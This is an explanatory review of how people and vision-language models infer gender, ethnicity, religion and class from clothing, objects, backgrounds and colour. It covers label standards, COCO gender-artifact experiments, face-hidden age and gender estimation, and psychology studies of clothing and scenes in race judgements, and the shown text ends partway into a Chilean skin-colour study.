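# Inferring gender, ethnicity, religion and class from clothing, objects and background: evidence from people and vision-language models

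## What counts as a non-facial cue, and what a guess is checked against

People use more than the face to guess a stranger's gender, ethnicity, nationality, religion and class from a photograph. A non-facial cue is anything else visible that could inform such a guess, such as clothes, belongings, posture, colours or the room behind the person. Vision-language models, which are AI systems that take images and text together, make similar guesses when they caption photographs, sort them or answer questions about them. Psychologists study how people respond to non-facial cues. Computer scientists study which cues occur in large image collections and how models respond to them, often when testing the models for bias.

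A photograph shows a person in a dark suit at an office window, facing away from the camera. An observer might infer from the suit, cropped hair and broad shoulders that the person is a man. The large room and city view might suggest wealth. A flag on the desk might suggest a nationality, a cross on the shelf a religion, and the skin tone of the hand on the windowsill an ethnicity. Any of these conclusions could be wrong. For example, the jacket may have padded shoulders, and the office may belong to someone else.

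### Sorting the cues

Dress means clothing, accessories, make-up and styled hair, the parts of appearance that a person can put on or change. Body shape and pose are a separate kind of cue, although in practice they mix with dress, since a person's outline depends on both their body and the cut of their clothes. Setting means the place and the objects around a person. Objects also deserve separate attention because an experimenter can add or remove one, such as a flag in an office, without changing the rest of the setting. Colour, which is part of both dress and setting, deserves separate attention too, because an experimenter can change a hat from blue to pink without changing anything else about it.

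Some features are partly body and partly dress. *Dress is a Fundamental Component of Person Perception* (Hester and Hehman, 2023) counts hair itself as body but its styling as dress, because hair grows from the body and its owner chooses the cut. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar line in FHIBE, a collection of 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people for testing models for bias. It groups hair type with skin and eye colour as "phenotypic" features, and facial hair with cosmetics and clothing as "performative" ones. Beards are hard to classify because they grow naturally but the wearer chooses whether to shave.

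Make-up is a form of dress worn on the face, so blurring the face removes it but swapping the clothes does not. Two studies of "appearance without the face" may therefore differ in whether they include make-up. Skin on the hands and neck is neither face nor dress, but it is much the same colour as the face, so hiding the face does not hide skin tone.

A headscarf is an item of dress, and it can be a strong cue. *Perceptions of persons who wear face coverings* notes in its review of earlier work that people use religious items to judge a person's religion and cultural heritage. But a headscarf also hides other cues by covering the hair, the ears and often the neck, and it changes the visible outline of the face.

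### Three standards for a correct guess

Whether "man" is the right answer for the figure at the window depends on what the answer is checked against. Researchers use three standards.

Self-reported identity is the category a person gives for themselves. Xiang and colleagues collected it for FHIBE by asking the people in the photographs for their pronouns and ancestry. They chose pronouns over gender identity because people are more likely to make pronouns public, so even these self-reports are only an indirect measure of gender.

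Perceived identity is the category that an observer assigns. *VisoGender* (Hall and colleagues, 2023) tests how models match pronouns to people in pictures. Its annotators judged each person's presentation from facial features, stereotypical clothing, hair and other signals. In *A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations for Fairness* (2021), annotators chose between "predominantly feminine", "predominantly masculine" and "unknown". Both papers warn that the label may differ from the person's own identity. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), which labels people in a very large web collection, also notes that an image can supply only perceived gender.

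The third standard is a dataset label. Sometimes this is an annotator's perception, but often researchers extracted gender afterwards from captions that weren't written to record it. The usual example is COCO, a widely used collection of captioned everyday photographs. Under the rule described in *REVISE* (2020), a tool for measuring bias in image collections, an image counts as male if at least one caption contains "man" and none mentions "woman", and the reverse for female. According to *Vision-Language Models Performing Zero-Shot Tasks Exhibit Gender-based Disparities* (2023), the resulting labels record the caption writers' perceptions of gender.

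The annotators' perceptions of gender that a model's guesses are checked against can themselves rest on non-facial cues. Bhargava and Forsyth (2019), in *Exposing and Correcting the Gender Bias in Image Captioning Datasets and Models*, found COCO captions that name a gender the picture does not show. One picture shows a snowboarder who is small in the frame and whose face is obscured. Another shows somebody cuddled up in bed, and most of the caption writers call the person female. The rule for extracting gender labels from captions gives an image no label if some writers put "man" and others "woman", but if a shared stereotype leads them all to the same guess, the image keeps its label and looks like a clear case. A model that guesses gender from the bed or the snow may then score well because the caption writers did the same.

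The same answer can be judged in three different ways, depending on the standard. Suppose the person at the office window is a woman, annotators with an "unknown" option choose it because the face is hidden, and one caption writer types "a man looking out of an office window" while the others write "person".

| Standard | Entry for the photograph | The answer "man" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-reported identity | woman | wrong |
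| Perceived identity | unknown | cannot be scored |
| Dataset label from captions | male | right |

A model that answered "woman" would be correct about the person and would lose a point on the benchmark.

How often the first two standards disagree depends on the group. *Use of race, ethnicity, and ancestry data in health research* (Lu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022) reviews the evidence for race. In one US health survey, the race others assigned matched self-reported race for 98% of White and 96% of Black participants, but for only 35% of Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Islander participants. In a Latin American project, interviewers' classifications matched respondents' own 61% of the time. These percentages don't measure how accurately people guess from photographs, because observers in this literature include interviewers, hospital staff and next of kin, many of whom could hear an accent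 or already knew the person.

Self-reports can also change. Lu and colleagues cite an analysis in which 6.1% of US census respondents gave a different race in 2010 than in 2000, and a survey in which 12% of adolescents reported one race at home and another at school. Perceived identity also matters separately from self-reported identity. People whom others classify as White report better health even when they do not identify as White, so a researcher who studies discrimination may need the perceived category.

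The available categories limit what a guess can be checked against. FHIBE has six pronoun categories. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* uses two gender categories, and reports that fewer than 1% of the perceived gender labels in FACET, another human-annotated collection, are "nonbinary". When there are only two categories, either label is wrong for someone who identifies as non-binary.

### Information, use and truth

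A cue is informative if it is correlated with an identity label in a given set of images. A suit may help to separate men from women in holiday snapshots but would be useless in a set where everybody wears one. The source of the label also matters, because a cue can be correlated much more strongly with the labels caption writers choose than with those people would give themselves.

Cue use means that changing the cue changes an observer's or a model's answer. The electrical socket on the office wall is informative about nationality, since socket designs differ between countries and most people who work in a country are its nationals. But few viewers would look at the socket, so it would not affect most viewers' answers.

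Psychologists have long distinguished "cue validity", how well a cue indicates a trait, from "cue utilization", how much observers rely on it. *A room with a cue* (Gosling and colleagues, 2002) compared the impressions observers formed from people's offices and bedrooms with the occupants' self-ratings, peer ratings and physical features of the rooms. In the clothing research that Hester and Hehman review, observers relied on neatness to judge conscientiousness, though it was a poor guide, and made no use of stylish appearance, which was associated with extraversion. These studies concern personality traits rather than identities, and they infer cue use from correlations between features and ratings. Showing that neatness causes judgements of conscientiousness would require an experiment that varies neatness.

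A conclusion about a person is true if it matches a stated standard for that person. An observer can use an informative cue and still reach a false conclusion. Xiang and colleagues found that CLIP, a model that matches images to text, often misgendered people whose hair did not fit the stereotype, such as people with he/him pronouns and long hair. Short hair may well be correlated with he/him pronouns across the whole collection, but guessing from hair length would still misgender these people.

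### How the models work, and how researchers test them

CLIP turns a picture into a list of numbers and a piece of text into another list of the same length. Each list is an embedding. Training on image-text pairs from the internet moves the embedding of a picture towards that of its own text and away from those of other texts. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(\mathbf{i},\mathbf{t}) = \frac{\mathbf{i}\cdot\mathbf{t}}{\lVert\mathbf{i}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{t}\rVert},$$

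where **i** is the image embedding and **t** the text embedding. It equals 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. To get a guess about the office photograph, a researcher computes the similarity for "a photo of a man" and for "a photo of a woman" and takes the higher. "Unclear" is a possible result only if the researcher adds a text for it. The same method works for other judgements: Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, used texts such as "a photo of a friendly person". One embedding covers the whole picture, so the suit and the window can shift the score along with the person.

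Models that answer in text divide the picture into patches and turn each patch into a vector, called a "visual token". These tokens pass through the same layers of the network as the words of the question, and the model then writes its answer word by word. The answer depends heavily on how the question is worded, so a neutral description is weak evidence that a model has no leaning. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026) tested four such models on generated pictures of workers with no visible face. Three of the four never mentioned a gender when asked to describe what a hairdresser was doing, but all four answered "male" for between 88% and 97% of the hairdressers when told to guess male or female.

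None of those guesses can be called false, because the pictures are synthetic and show no real person whose self-reported identity could be checked. The guesses are unlikely for the occupation, though, since women make up 92% of US hairdressers.

To find out whether a cue is informative, researchers often train a classifier on it and report the AUC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%. Suppose a classifier scores how likely images are to be labeled "female", and gives 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 to three images labeled "female" and 0.5 and 0.2 to two labeled "male". The image labeled "female" has the higher score in five of the six female-male pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 83%.

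AUC has an advantage over accuracy when one class is larger. *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (Meister, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) studied COCO images, 69.2% of which carry the label "male". A program that always answered "male" would be right 69.2% of the time but have an AUC of 50%. To find where the information about the label lies, Meister and colleagues trained classifiers on altered copies of the images, with the person covered or the background blanked out. An AUC above 50% on such copies shows that what remains is informative about the label. It doesn't show that CLIP or any other model uses that information, and Meister and colleagues say that a model trained for another task may not pick up a cue that is present. They also doubt that such a classifier predicts gender in any coherent sense.

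To test whether a person or model uses a cue, a researcher has to change that cue. Counterfactual images differ in only one feature, so a researcher can trace a change in the answer to that feature. Hausladen and colleagues give smiling as an example of why such images are needed. If younger people smile more in photographs, and a smile makes a face seem warmer, then ordinary photographs will make youth itself look like a cause of warmth. Smiling is a confounder here because it varies with age and also affects the answer. Hausladen and colleagues used 18,000 synthetic faces in which age, gender, race, smiling, lighting and pose vary independently.

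Marin-Llobet and colleagues did the same for dress by changing only the colour of a nurse's scrubs. In one model, pink scrubs more than doubled the female association measured inside the network, compared with blue scrubs. The researchers had picked the colours, so the model was responding to a cue that carried no information about any wearer. However, a shift in this internal measure need not change the model's answer.

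Real image sets vary in how close they come to changing only one feature. Hausladen and colleagues found small differences in brightness between the gender and race groups of their synthetic faces, even though human raters had checked the manipulations. Clothing can be harder to change on its own. Removing a headscarf from a photograph, for example, means inventing the hair beneath it, so the two pictures also differ in hairstyle.

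## Gender information in the objects, background and colours of photographs

A classifier can often guess the gender label of a photograph even when a black rectangle covers the person. Meister and colleagues showed this for COCO and for OpenImages, another large collection of everyday photographs.

The classifier was ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The researchers trained a new copy of the network for each type of alteration and tested it on other photographs altered in the same way, so each copy could learn to use whatever information remained.

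The COCO gender labels came from captions, as in *REVISE*, but at least two of an image's five captions had to name the gender, while *REVISE* required one. The OpenImages labels came from annotators who looked at each person.

### What each alteration leaves

The table gives AUCs in per cent, where 50 is guessing. A dash means that the researchers did not report that test.

| What the classifier receives | COCO | OpenImages |
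| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole image | 93.4 | 81.1 |
| Whole image with the face covered | 92.0 | 79.8 |
| Person only, background blacked out | 92.7 | – |
| Background, with the person's outline filled in | 79.6 | – |
| Person's silhouette alone | 74.8 | – |
| Background, with a rectangle over the person | 70.8 | 63.1 |
| The rectangle alone | 58.0 | 62.2 |
| A list of the objects in the image | 75.4 | 63.3 |
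| Average red, green and blue values | 58.0 | 59.1 |

Blacking out the background barely affects the classifier on COCO, because the person alone provides nearly all the information it needs. The background is informative too, since the classifier still scores 70.8% on images with the person covered. But the two sources overlap, so when a man stands on a ski slope, the slope mostly provides the same gender cues as his appearance.

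Masking a person along their outline leaves more information than covering them with a rectangle, since an outline can show hair length and the cut of clothes. To isolate pose, Meister and colleagues reduced each person to 17 body points, which gave an AUC of 64.8%. When they scaled every figure to the same size and centred it, the AUC fell to 58.0%. The figures that scored as most "male" were small in the frame and in action, such as jumping or playing a sport, while the most "female" ones were larger and standing still.

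The size of the rectangle a person occupies helps predict their labelled gender, even with the contents removed, because photographs in these collections frame men and women differently. In COCO, people labelled female take up 18% of the image on average and people labelled male 13%. The position of the person's centre adds almost nothing, with an AUC of 51.5%.

### Which objects, and why colour

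For the object test, the researchers gave a simpler classifier only a list of which of COCO's 80 annotated object types appear in each image. Skateboards, ties and snowboards were among the strongest signs of "male", and hair driers, handbags and teddy bears were among the strongest signs of "female". *Visual Analytics for Efficient Image Exploration and User-Guided Image Captioning* (2023) similarly describes surfboards, skis, cars and motorcycles in COCO as appearing with "man" far more often than with "woman".

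The object list includes ties and handbags, which count as dress here, so it doesn't isolate the setting. This may partly explain why the list gives a higher AUC than the image with the person covered, since a rectangle over the person would usually hide a tie.

Gender information is also spread across many types of object. The classifier reached 72.1% with only the 14 most gendered types, but it still reached 66.8% with 30 random types and 58.0% with ten. Deleting the skateboards and handbags from a dataset would therefore leave plenty of other objects from which a classifier could learn gender.

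The objects that mattered most in OpenImages are harder to explain, and their links to gender look more like accidents of collection than stereotypes. Tiaras, bathtubs and sombreros pointed to "male", while shotguns, goats and ducks pointed to "female". OpenImages has 599 object types but an average of only 3.7 annotated objects per training image, so many of the types must be rare, and a handful of pictures could probably determine which gender tiaras are linked to.

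Even when the classifier received only the average red, green and blue values of each image, it predicted the gender label better than chance. Meister and colleagues suggest that this is because many images labelled "male" show grassy sports fields, while many labelled "female" are close-ups of people, generally with lighter skin. If so, average colour reflects framing and skin tone as well as setting.

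A second test also suggests that colour carries gender information. When the researchers shrank COCO images to 28 by 28 pixels, too coarse for shapes to help much, the AUC was 61.9% in colour and 51.9% in greyscale.

### How far the background cues carry over

Meister and colleagues also trained classifiers on one collection and tested them on the other. With nothing in the photographs covered, a classifier trained on COCO reached 91.2% on OpenImages, so what it had learned about people's appearance carried over well. A classifier trained on OpenImages reached 76.4% on COCO.

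The evidence that background cues carry over between datasets is much weaker. With the person covered by a rectangle, the classifier trained on COCO reached 60.7% on OpenImages, which is above chance. The researchers take such results as a sign that gender artifacts may be common across datasets. But a COCO classifier given only the empty rectangle did slightly better on OpenImages, at 63.2%, so the rectangle's size and shape could explain the entire 60.7%. When the classifier was trained on OpenImages and tested on COCO, the background did improve accuracy, from 54.4% with the rectangle alone to 57.9% with the covered image, though a classifier trained on COCO itself reached about 71%.

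The results within each collection also suggest that COCO's backgrounds are unusually informative about its labels. On COCO, the background adds about 13 points to the score from the rectangle alone. On OpenImages, it adds about one point, or about five when the researchers used a white covering instead of a black one.

One possible reason is that COCO's caption writers sometimes guessed a gender from the scene, as with the distant snowboarder, whereas the OpenImages annotators could choose "unknown". Another is that COCO contains many sports pictures. These experiments can't separate the two explanations.

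Gender associations learned from ImageNet are a less likely explanation, because a network first trained on a collection without any people still reached 68.6% on COCO with the person covered. An imbalance between "male" and "female" images is also less likely, because using equal numbers changed little. The correlations are not limited to these two collections, since *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025) reports similar ones in four collections used to test models for gender bias.

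All these AUCs are best read as minimum estimates of how well gender can be predicted from the images. On OpenImages, blacking out everything outside a rectangle around the person raised the AUC from 81.1% to 89.6%. Deleting pixels cannot add information about gender, so the classifier given the whole image must have missed some.

### Fairness through blindness

One way to try to make a vision system fair, called fairness through blindness, is to remove whatever reveals gender before training, in the hope that a model that can't tell men from women can't treat them differently. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) gives the standard objection that other data often encode the same attribute. For example, deleting the fields for a Facebook user's sex and the sex they are interested in would almost certainly not hide that the user is gay, because months or years of online activity can also reveal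 it.

For photographs, the equivalent of hiding gender from a system is to blur faces or remove people entirely, according to *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024). This doesn't remove all the gender information. When the person in a COCO image is covered, a classifier can still predict gender with an AUC of 70.8%. A designer could also remove skateboards, sports fields and colour, but a system that has to recognise objects needs them. Removing people causes a similar problem for a system that has to recognise what they are doing.

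Meister and colleagues tested a more selective method, which Tianlu Wang and colleagues had published in 2019. In this adversarial method, one network learns to blank out the pixels that help another predict gender. Of the pixels it removed from COCO images, 76.8% were in the background and only 23.2% were in the person.

When a COCO image contains a single person of average size, more than 80% of it is background, so a method that deleted pixels at random would take more than 76.8% of them from there. The figure therefore doesn't show that most of the gender information lies outside the person. On average, the method blanked out about a fifth of the background, and the objects it most often affected included giraffes, trains and buses, which an object-recognition system is supposed to find.

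The argument is weaker against some methods that cover people than against others. Meister and colleagues apply it to a 2018 captioning method by Lisa Anne Hendricks and colleagues, which trains a model to favour neither "man" nor "woman" when the person is hidden. But that method doesn't require an uninformative background. The training is meant to reduce the model's use of objects such as snowboards to predict gender, and it would be pointless if those objects carried no information about gender.

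Meister and colleagues recommend methods that explicitly take gender into account, rather than blindness to it. For example, a designer can measure errors separately for images labelled "female" and "male", or train a separate classifier for each group. They also stress that gender artifacts are not necessarily harmful. Some differences between pictures of men and women reflect historically important distinctions, and Meister and colleagues think which ones to remove should depend on the application and the people it affects.

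### Hiding only the face

Covering a whole person hides their clothes as well as their face. In one test, Meister and colleagues hid only the face, and the AUC fell by less than two points, from 93.4% to 92.0% on COCO and from 81.1% to 79.8% on OpenImages. Filling in the whole person on COCO lowered it to 79.6%. Body, hair and dress therefore provide most of the information that the face would have added. The researchers used software to find the faces, so any it missed stayed visible. They also didn't test hiding the clothes while leaving the face visible, so we can't tell from their figures how much dress contributes on its own.

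Later studies of age and gender estimation make the same comparison with less of the background visible. Kuprashevich and Tolstykh (2023), in *MiVOLO*, trained a model on separate crops of the face and the body, often withholding the face so that the model learned to work without it. They then removed the faces from three test collections. Kuprashevich, Alekseenko and Tolstykh (2024), in *Beyond Specialization*, gave vision-language models crops of 3,062 people, with and without the face, and asked for each person's age and perceived gender. The pictures came from LAGENDA, one of the three collections used in *MiVOLO*.

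| Model and images | Gender accuracy, face visible | Face hidden | Age error in years, face visible | Face hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiVOLO, LAGENDA | 97.4% | 93.6% | 4.0 | 7.4 |
| MiVOLO, IMDB-clean (celebrities) | 99.6% | 96.7% | 4.1 | 6.7 |
| MiVOLO, UTKFace | 98.8% | 98.7% | 3.7 | 4.6 |
| GPT-4o, LAGENDA sample | 98.7% | 96.9% | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B, LAGENDA sample | 99.5% | 97.8% | 6.2 | 9.6 |
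| LLaVA 1.5 7B, LAGENDA sample | 99.4% | 94.9% | 7.6 | 18.4 |

Gender accuracy stays high in every row. But without the face, GPT-4o makes more than twice as many mistakes and LLaVA-NeXT more than four times as many, so the face helps.

These accuracies apply to fairly clear cases. Ten annotators judged each person in LAGENDA, and Kuprashevich and Tolstykh discarded gender labels on which fewer than 75% of them agreed. People whose dress suggested different genders to different annotators are therefore probably missing from the test. The labels also record perceived, not self-reported, gender. The 2024 sample lost more pictures because an OpenAI model refused to answer for over 21% of those originally chosen.

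### Age, race and household consumption

The face matters more for age. Hiding it raised MiVOLO's average error on LAGENDA from 4.0 to 7.4 years. But on a sample of the celebrity pictures, crowd workers were wrong by 7.2 years on average, slightly more than MiVOLO's 6.7 years with the faces removed.

In *P-Age*, Ali, Marisetty and Bremond (2023) sorted 1,672 stock videos into four groups: babies and children, teenagers, adults and the elderly. A model given footage of the whole body was right 87.6% of the time with faces visible, 77.6% with faces blurred and 76.9% with them blacked out. Adding a second network for the face raised accuracy with visible faces to 89.6%. These results may understate how much the body reveals about age, because the researchers appear to have altered the faces only for testing. Meister and colleagues, by contrast, retrained their classifier after each alteration,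 so it could learn from whatever was left.

For race, the closest comparison comes from wearable cameras, which point away from the wearer's face. In *EgoPrivacy*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could tell a wearer's gender, race and age group from such footage. Crowd workers supplied the labels. Race had three categories (Asian, Black and White) because other groups were too small in the data.

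| Attribute | Always guessing by the commonest group | Best model without extra training | Best model trained on such videos |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gender | 60.7% | 73.2% | 71.8% |
| Race | 54.2% | 65.4% | 72.0% |
| Age group | 79.5% | 79.6% | 80.7% |

The videos revealed very little about age. Li and colleagues count it among the exposed attributes because 80% accuracy is far above the 33% expected from random guessing among three groups, but always guessing the most common age group would do almost as well. The gains for gender and race are real, but they don't come only from the setting. When the researchers examined which parts of the picture mattered most, they found that one model relied heavily on the wearer's hands, which show skin colour.

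Rooms can indicate class even with nobody in them. Song (2022), in *Predicting Economic Welfare with Images on Wealth*, used pictures from Dollar Street, a website that documents homes around the world and each household's monthly consumption. Song trained a network on photographs of bathrooms, bedrooms, living rooms, dining places, roofs, showers and stoves from 410 homes, keeping a fifth for testing. The predictions accounted for about 80% of the variation in the logarithm of consumption (an R-squared of 0.80), and predictions from stoves alone accounted for about 74%.

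That is a strong result from a small test of about 80 homes. The homes are in dozens of countries, so the network may partly have learned to tell poor countries from rich ones, which is easier than ranking two households on the same street. The consumption figures are also not fully independent of the pictures, because the Dollar Street team estimated consumption partly from a family's reported possessions when direct information was missing.

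## How people use dress and setting to categorise others

When people look at a stranger, they may not use objects such as skateboards, which help predict gender labels in COCO, or stoves, which help predict a household's consumption. In *Looking the Part*, Freeman, Penner and colleagues (2011) tested whether people use clothes when they judge race. They dressed computer-generated faces as businesspeople or janitors and asked students whether each person was White or Black. The clothes changed some answers but mattered far less than the faces.

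### Business clothes and a janitor's uniform

The researchers generated 16 faces, eight of them male, with software built from laser scans of real heads. They morphed each face into 13 versions, numbered from −6 for the most typically White to +6 for the most typically Black. Each student saw eight of the people in business clothes and the other eight in a janitor's uniform, and the researchers swapped the outfits for other students. Showing each student only one outfit per person probably made the purpose of the experiment harder to guess.

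In the first experiment, 34 undergraduates pressed a key for "White" or "Black" as quickly and accurately as they could. Of these students, 26 described themselves as White and one as Black. Freeman and colleagues analysed the answers with logistic regression, which measures effects in log-odds. If *p* is the probability that a student answers "Black", the log-odds are

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Replacing the most typically White version of a face with the most typically Black one raised the log-odds by 13.47, compared with 0.18 for replacing business clothes with a janitor's uniform.

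The effect of the 0.18 shift in log-odds, measured in percentage points, depends on how often students called a face Black. They called the face at the midpoint of the range Black between 60% and 70% of the time. A probability of 65% has log-odds of 0.62. Splitting the shift evenly around that value gives log-odds of 0.53 in business clothes and 0.71 in the uniform, or about 63% and 67%. The uniform therefore produced about four more "Black" answers per hundred than business clothes did. On a face that students called Black 99% of the time, the same shift would add only about 0.2 of a percentage point.

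Moving a face by one of the range's 12 steps raised the log-odds by about 1.12 on average, roughly six times the effect of changing the clothes.

Freeman and colleagues also found that clothes affected judgements more when the face was more ambiguous, and they see this as a sign that stereotypes have more influence in those cases. But students gave nearly the same answer every time for the clearest faces, so no outfit could have changed those answers much. If clothes shifted the log-odds of every judgement by the same small amount, the percentages would still change most near 50%.

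In the first experiment, the effect of clothes on the answers was only just statistically significant, with a *z* score of 2.10 against the usual threshold of 1.96. A second experiment with 21 students gave a slightly larger coefficient, 0.26, with a *z* of 2.42. The finding about ambiguous faces was weaker the second time, with a *z* of 1.92. The researchers report this as *p* = .05, but it works out at about .055. Two small experiments with similar results are better evidence than one, but the true effect could easily be half as large as these estimates, or larger than them.

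The study had no neutral outfit, so it can't show whether the suit made people look White, the uniform made them look Black, or both. Freeman and colleagues also caution that status may not be the stereotype responsible. Janitors and businesspeople differ in other ways, such as pay, how intelligent people assume they are and whether they do "dirty work".

### How a uniform could affect a judgement of race

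Freeman and colleagues explain the effect with an interactive model of person perception. In this model, the categories "White" and "Black" are both partly active for a few hundred milliseconds and compete with each other. Stereotypes can influence this competition before the viewer settles on a race.

The uniform affects the race judgement indirectly. It suggests the occupation "janitor", which activates a stereotype of low status. Many Americans also associate low status with being Black, so the stereotype adds some activation to the "Black" category. Business clothes add some to the "White" category in the same way, through high status.

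To test whether this could produce the students' answers, the researchers built a small network in which each node stands for one idea, such as "janitor attire", "low status" or "Black". At every step, each node adds up what it receives:

$$\text{net}_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,o_j + \text{ext}_i + \varepsilon.$$

Here $o_j$ is the activation of another node (or zero if its activation is negative), $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection from it, $\text{ext}_i$ is any input from outside the network, and $\varepsilon$ is a little random noise. Excitatory connections have a strength of 0.2 and inhibitory ones −0.1. A node's activation also decays towards zero, so it fades without continued input.

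The network represents the face as two inputs that always sum to 1. A face at −3, for example, gives 0.75 to "White facial cues" and 0.25 to "Black facial cues", while the midpoint face gives 0.5 to each. The clothes switch on one of the two attire nodes. A further input, representing the instruction to judge race, strengthens the race categories and suppresses the occupations.

When the network receives a clearly White face above a janitor's uniform, the face strongly excites "White", which in turn excites "high status". The uniform excites "janitor" only weakly, because the task is to judge race, but some of that activation still spreads to "low status" and from there to "Black". The network usually settles on "White", but before it does, "Black" is more active than it would have been with a suit. When the face is midway between Black and White, it favours neither race, so the extra activation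 decides the outcome more often.

The network's answers matched the students' almost perfectly, with an R-squared of 0.99. But most of what it had to reproduce was the rise in "Black" answers as the faces changed, which any reasonable model would capture. The researchers also set the connection strengths partly by intuition and from earlier simulations. The close fit shows that the proposed route can produce the effect, but it doesn't rule out others.

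If the midpoint face were balanced, students should have called it Black half the time, but they did so more often. To reproduce this lean, the researchers made the connection between "Black" and "low status" slightly stronger than the others, at 0.203. They link the lean to hypodescent, a tendency to place people of mixed ancestry in the lower-status group. Thorstenson, Pazda and colleagues (2019) describe one proposed reason for hypodescent: people see a risk in wrongly accepting an outsider as a member of their own group. The lean may also come from how the software made the face. Its midpoint is an average of measurements, and a face halfway between two averages may not look halfway between them.

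### What mouse movements add

A key press records only the final answer, so in the second experiment the students answered with a computer mouse. They clicked "Start" at the bottom of the screen, saw a face and moved the cursor to "White" or "Black" in the top corners. The computer recorded the cursor's position about 70 times a second. Students who waited more than 400 milliseconds before moving got a message asking them to start sooner, so that they would move while still deciding.

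For each answer, the researchers measured the area between the cursor's path and a straight line to the chosen button. A large area means the hand bent towards the other button. They compared answers that fitted the stereotype suggested by the clothes with answers that went against it.

When students categorised a person in a janitor's uniform as White, their hands veered further towards the "Black" response than when their answer fitted the stereotype for the clothes. Their hands also veered further towards "White" when they categorised a person in business clothes as Black. The difference was small, at 0.07, compared with 0.80 between the clearest and most ambiguous faces. In both cases, the students started moving after about 200 milliseconds and finished after about 1,170, so the difference didn't come from hesitation.

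Counting only changed answers would therefore underestimate how often people use clothes as a cue. Freeman and colleagues also argue that clothes always have some influence, even when they don't change the answer. The mouse-tracking data can't establish that, because the extra bend in the mouse paths is an average over many trials, and clothes could have influenced some trials strongly and others not at all.

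*Motivated Categories*, a 2023 review, treats mouse-tracking as evidence that expectations affect categorisation early, before people apply stereotypes to the category they have chosen, but a task with two buttons can't show whether clothes change how a face looks. People may move the mouse towards "Black" because a uniform makes the face look darker, or because it makes "Black" seem a better guess about a face that looks the same. In both cases they are using the uniform as a cue.

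### American and Chinese scenes

*The Neural Basis of Contextual Influences on Face Categorization* (Freeman, Ma and colleagues, 2015) reports a similar experiment that varied the setting. The researchers placed faces in the middle of American, Chinese or neutral scenes, such as a traditional American restaurant, a traditional Chinese house or a grassy field. The faces ranged in nine steps from typically Asian to typically White. The researchers analysed answers from 17 White Americans and 14 Chinese participants, who each judged 432 pictures by pressing a button while in a brain scanner.

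Compared with neutral scenes, American scenes made participants more likely to answer "White", and Chinese scenes made them more likely to answer "Asian". Participants also answered faster when the face and the scene matched, although this was clear only for the Chinese scenes.

The table compares the three experiments. The last column shows the effect of the clothes or scene divided by the effect of going from one end of the range of faces to the other.

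| Experiment | Participants analysed | Effect of clothes or scene (log-odds) | *z* | Effect of the full range of faces (log-odds) | Clothes or scene as a share of faces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clothes, key press | 34 | 0.18 | 2.10 | 13.47 | 1.3% |
| Clothes, mouse | 21 | 0.26 | 2.42 | 18.05 | 1.4% |
| Scenes, button press | 31 | 0.18 | 4.31 | 4.62 | 3.9% |

The statistical evidence is much stronger for the scene effect than for either clothing effect, although the effects are about the same size. This is partly because each participant gave about twice as many answers and saw every face in all three kinds of scene. If people call a face White half the time, replacing a Chinese scene with an American one would raise that rate by four to five percentage points. The share in the last column is higher mainly because participants found these faces harder to tell apart.

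Earlier research had suggested that East Asians pay more attention to context than Westerners do, so the researchers expected that the Chinese participants might respond more to the scenes. They found no significant difference, but with groups this small they would probably have missed all but a large one. In the scans, the retrosplenial and orbitofrontal cortex, which help to relate objects to their surroundings, became more active as the face and scene matched more closely. Activity in the retrosplenial cortex partly accounted for the effect of matching on speed.

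Jonathan Freeman and Nalini Ambady worked on both the clothing and the scene experiments, and an earlier study by Freeman's team with the same faces and scenes gave consistent results. Because these teams overlap, a large replication of the clothing experiment by other researchers would still be valuable. Tskhay and Rule (2015) offer some outside support for the general idea, reporting in *Semantic Information Influences Race Categorization From Faces* that varying the information associated with each face also influenced the race people chose.

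### Status and the race that interviewers record

The sociologists Andrew Penner and Aliya Saperstein, who worked on the clothing experiments, had already studied race and status in US surveys. Interviewers who record the same person's race in different years don't always choose the same category, and Penner and Saperstein found that the changes were linked to social status. Freeman and colleagues summarise this research as showing that knowing somebody has been in prison, has been poor or has died by homicide can influence the race that others assign to them.

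Critics reply that classification error could produce such a pattern even if status had no influence on anyone. Suppose, for example, that interviewers who never made mistakes would record 8,000 people as White and 2,000 as Black, and that 10% of the first group and 40% of the second are poor. Suppose also that actual interviewers tick the wrong box 2% of the time, at random.

In the first year, 800 poor people are recorded as "White", 784 who belong to the first group and 16 recorded that way by mistake. The next year, interviewers correct nearly all of the 16 mistakes and make new ones about some of the 784, so about 31 of the 800 (3.9%) change from "White" to "Black". Among people who are not poor, about 165 out of 7,080 (2.3%) change. Poor people seem more likely to "become" Black, even though no interviewer considered poverty, because a "White" record is more often a mistake when the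 person is poor.

The survey evidence therefore depends on whether the changes are larger than random mistakes would produce, and whether a person's recorded race changes after their circumstances do. The clothing experiments avoid the problem because the researchers assigned the outfits, so ancestry could not affect the clothing. They make it more plausible that signs of status influence the race an interviewer records. But a shift of about four points on the most ambiguous faces, and much less on the others, is too small to show that status explains most of the changes in surveys. Interviewers also have more information than a picture provides.

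In the interactive model, perceptions of race and status influence each other, so skin colour should also affect judgements of status. *Who Differentiates by Skin Color?* (Torres, Salgado and colleagues, 2019), a study in Chile, fits this prediction. The researchers photographed 120 students, in the clothes they had on that day, at four institutions in Santiago, from a vocational training centre to a highly selective university. They then asked 271 other students to place the people in the photographs on a ladder of social status, and collected 8,130 ratings.

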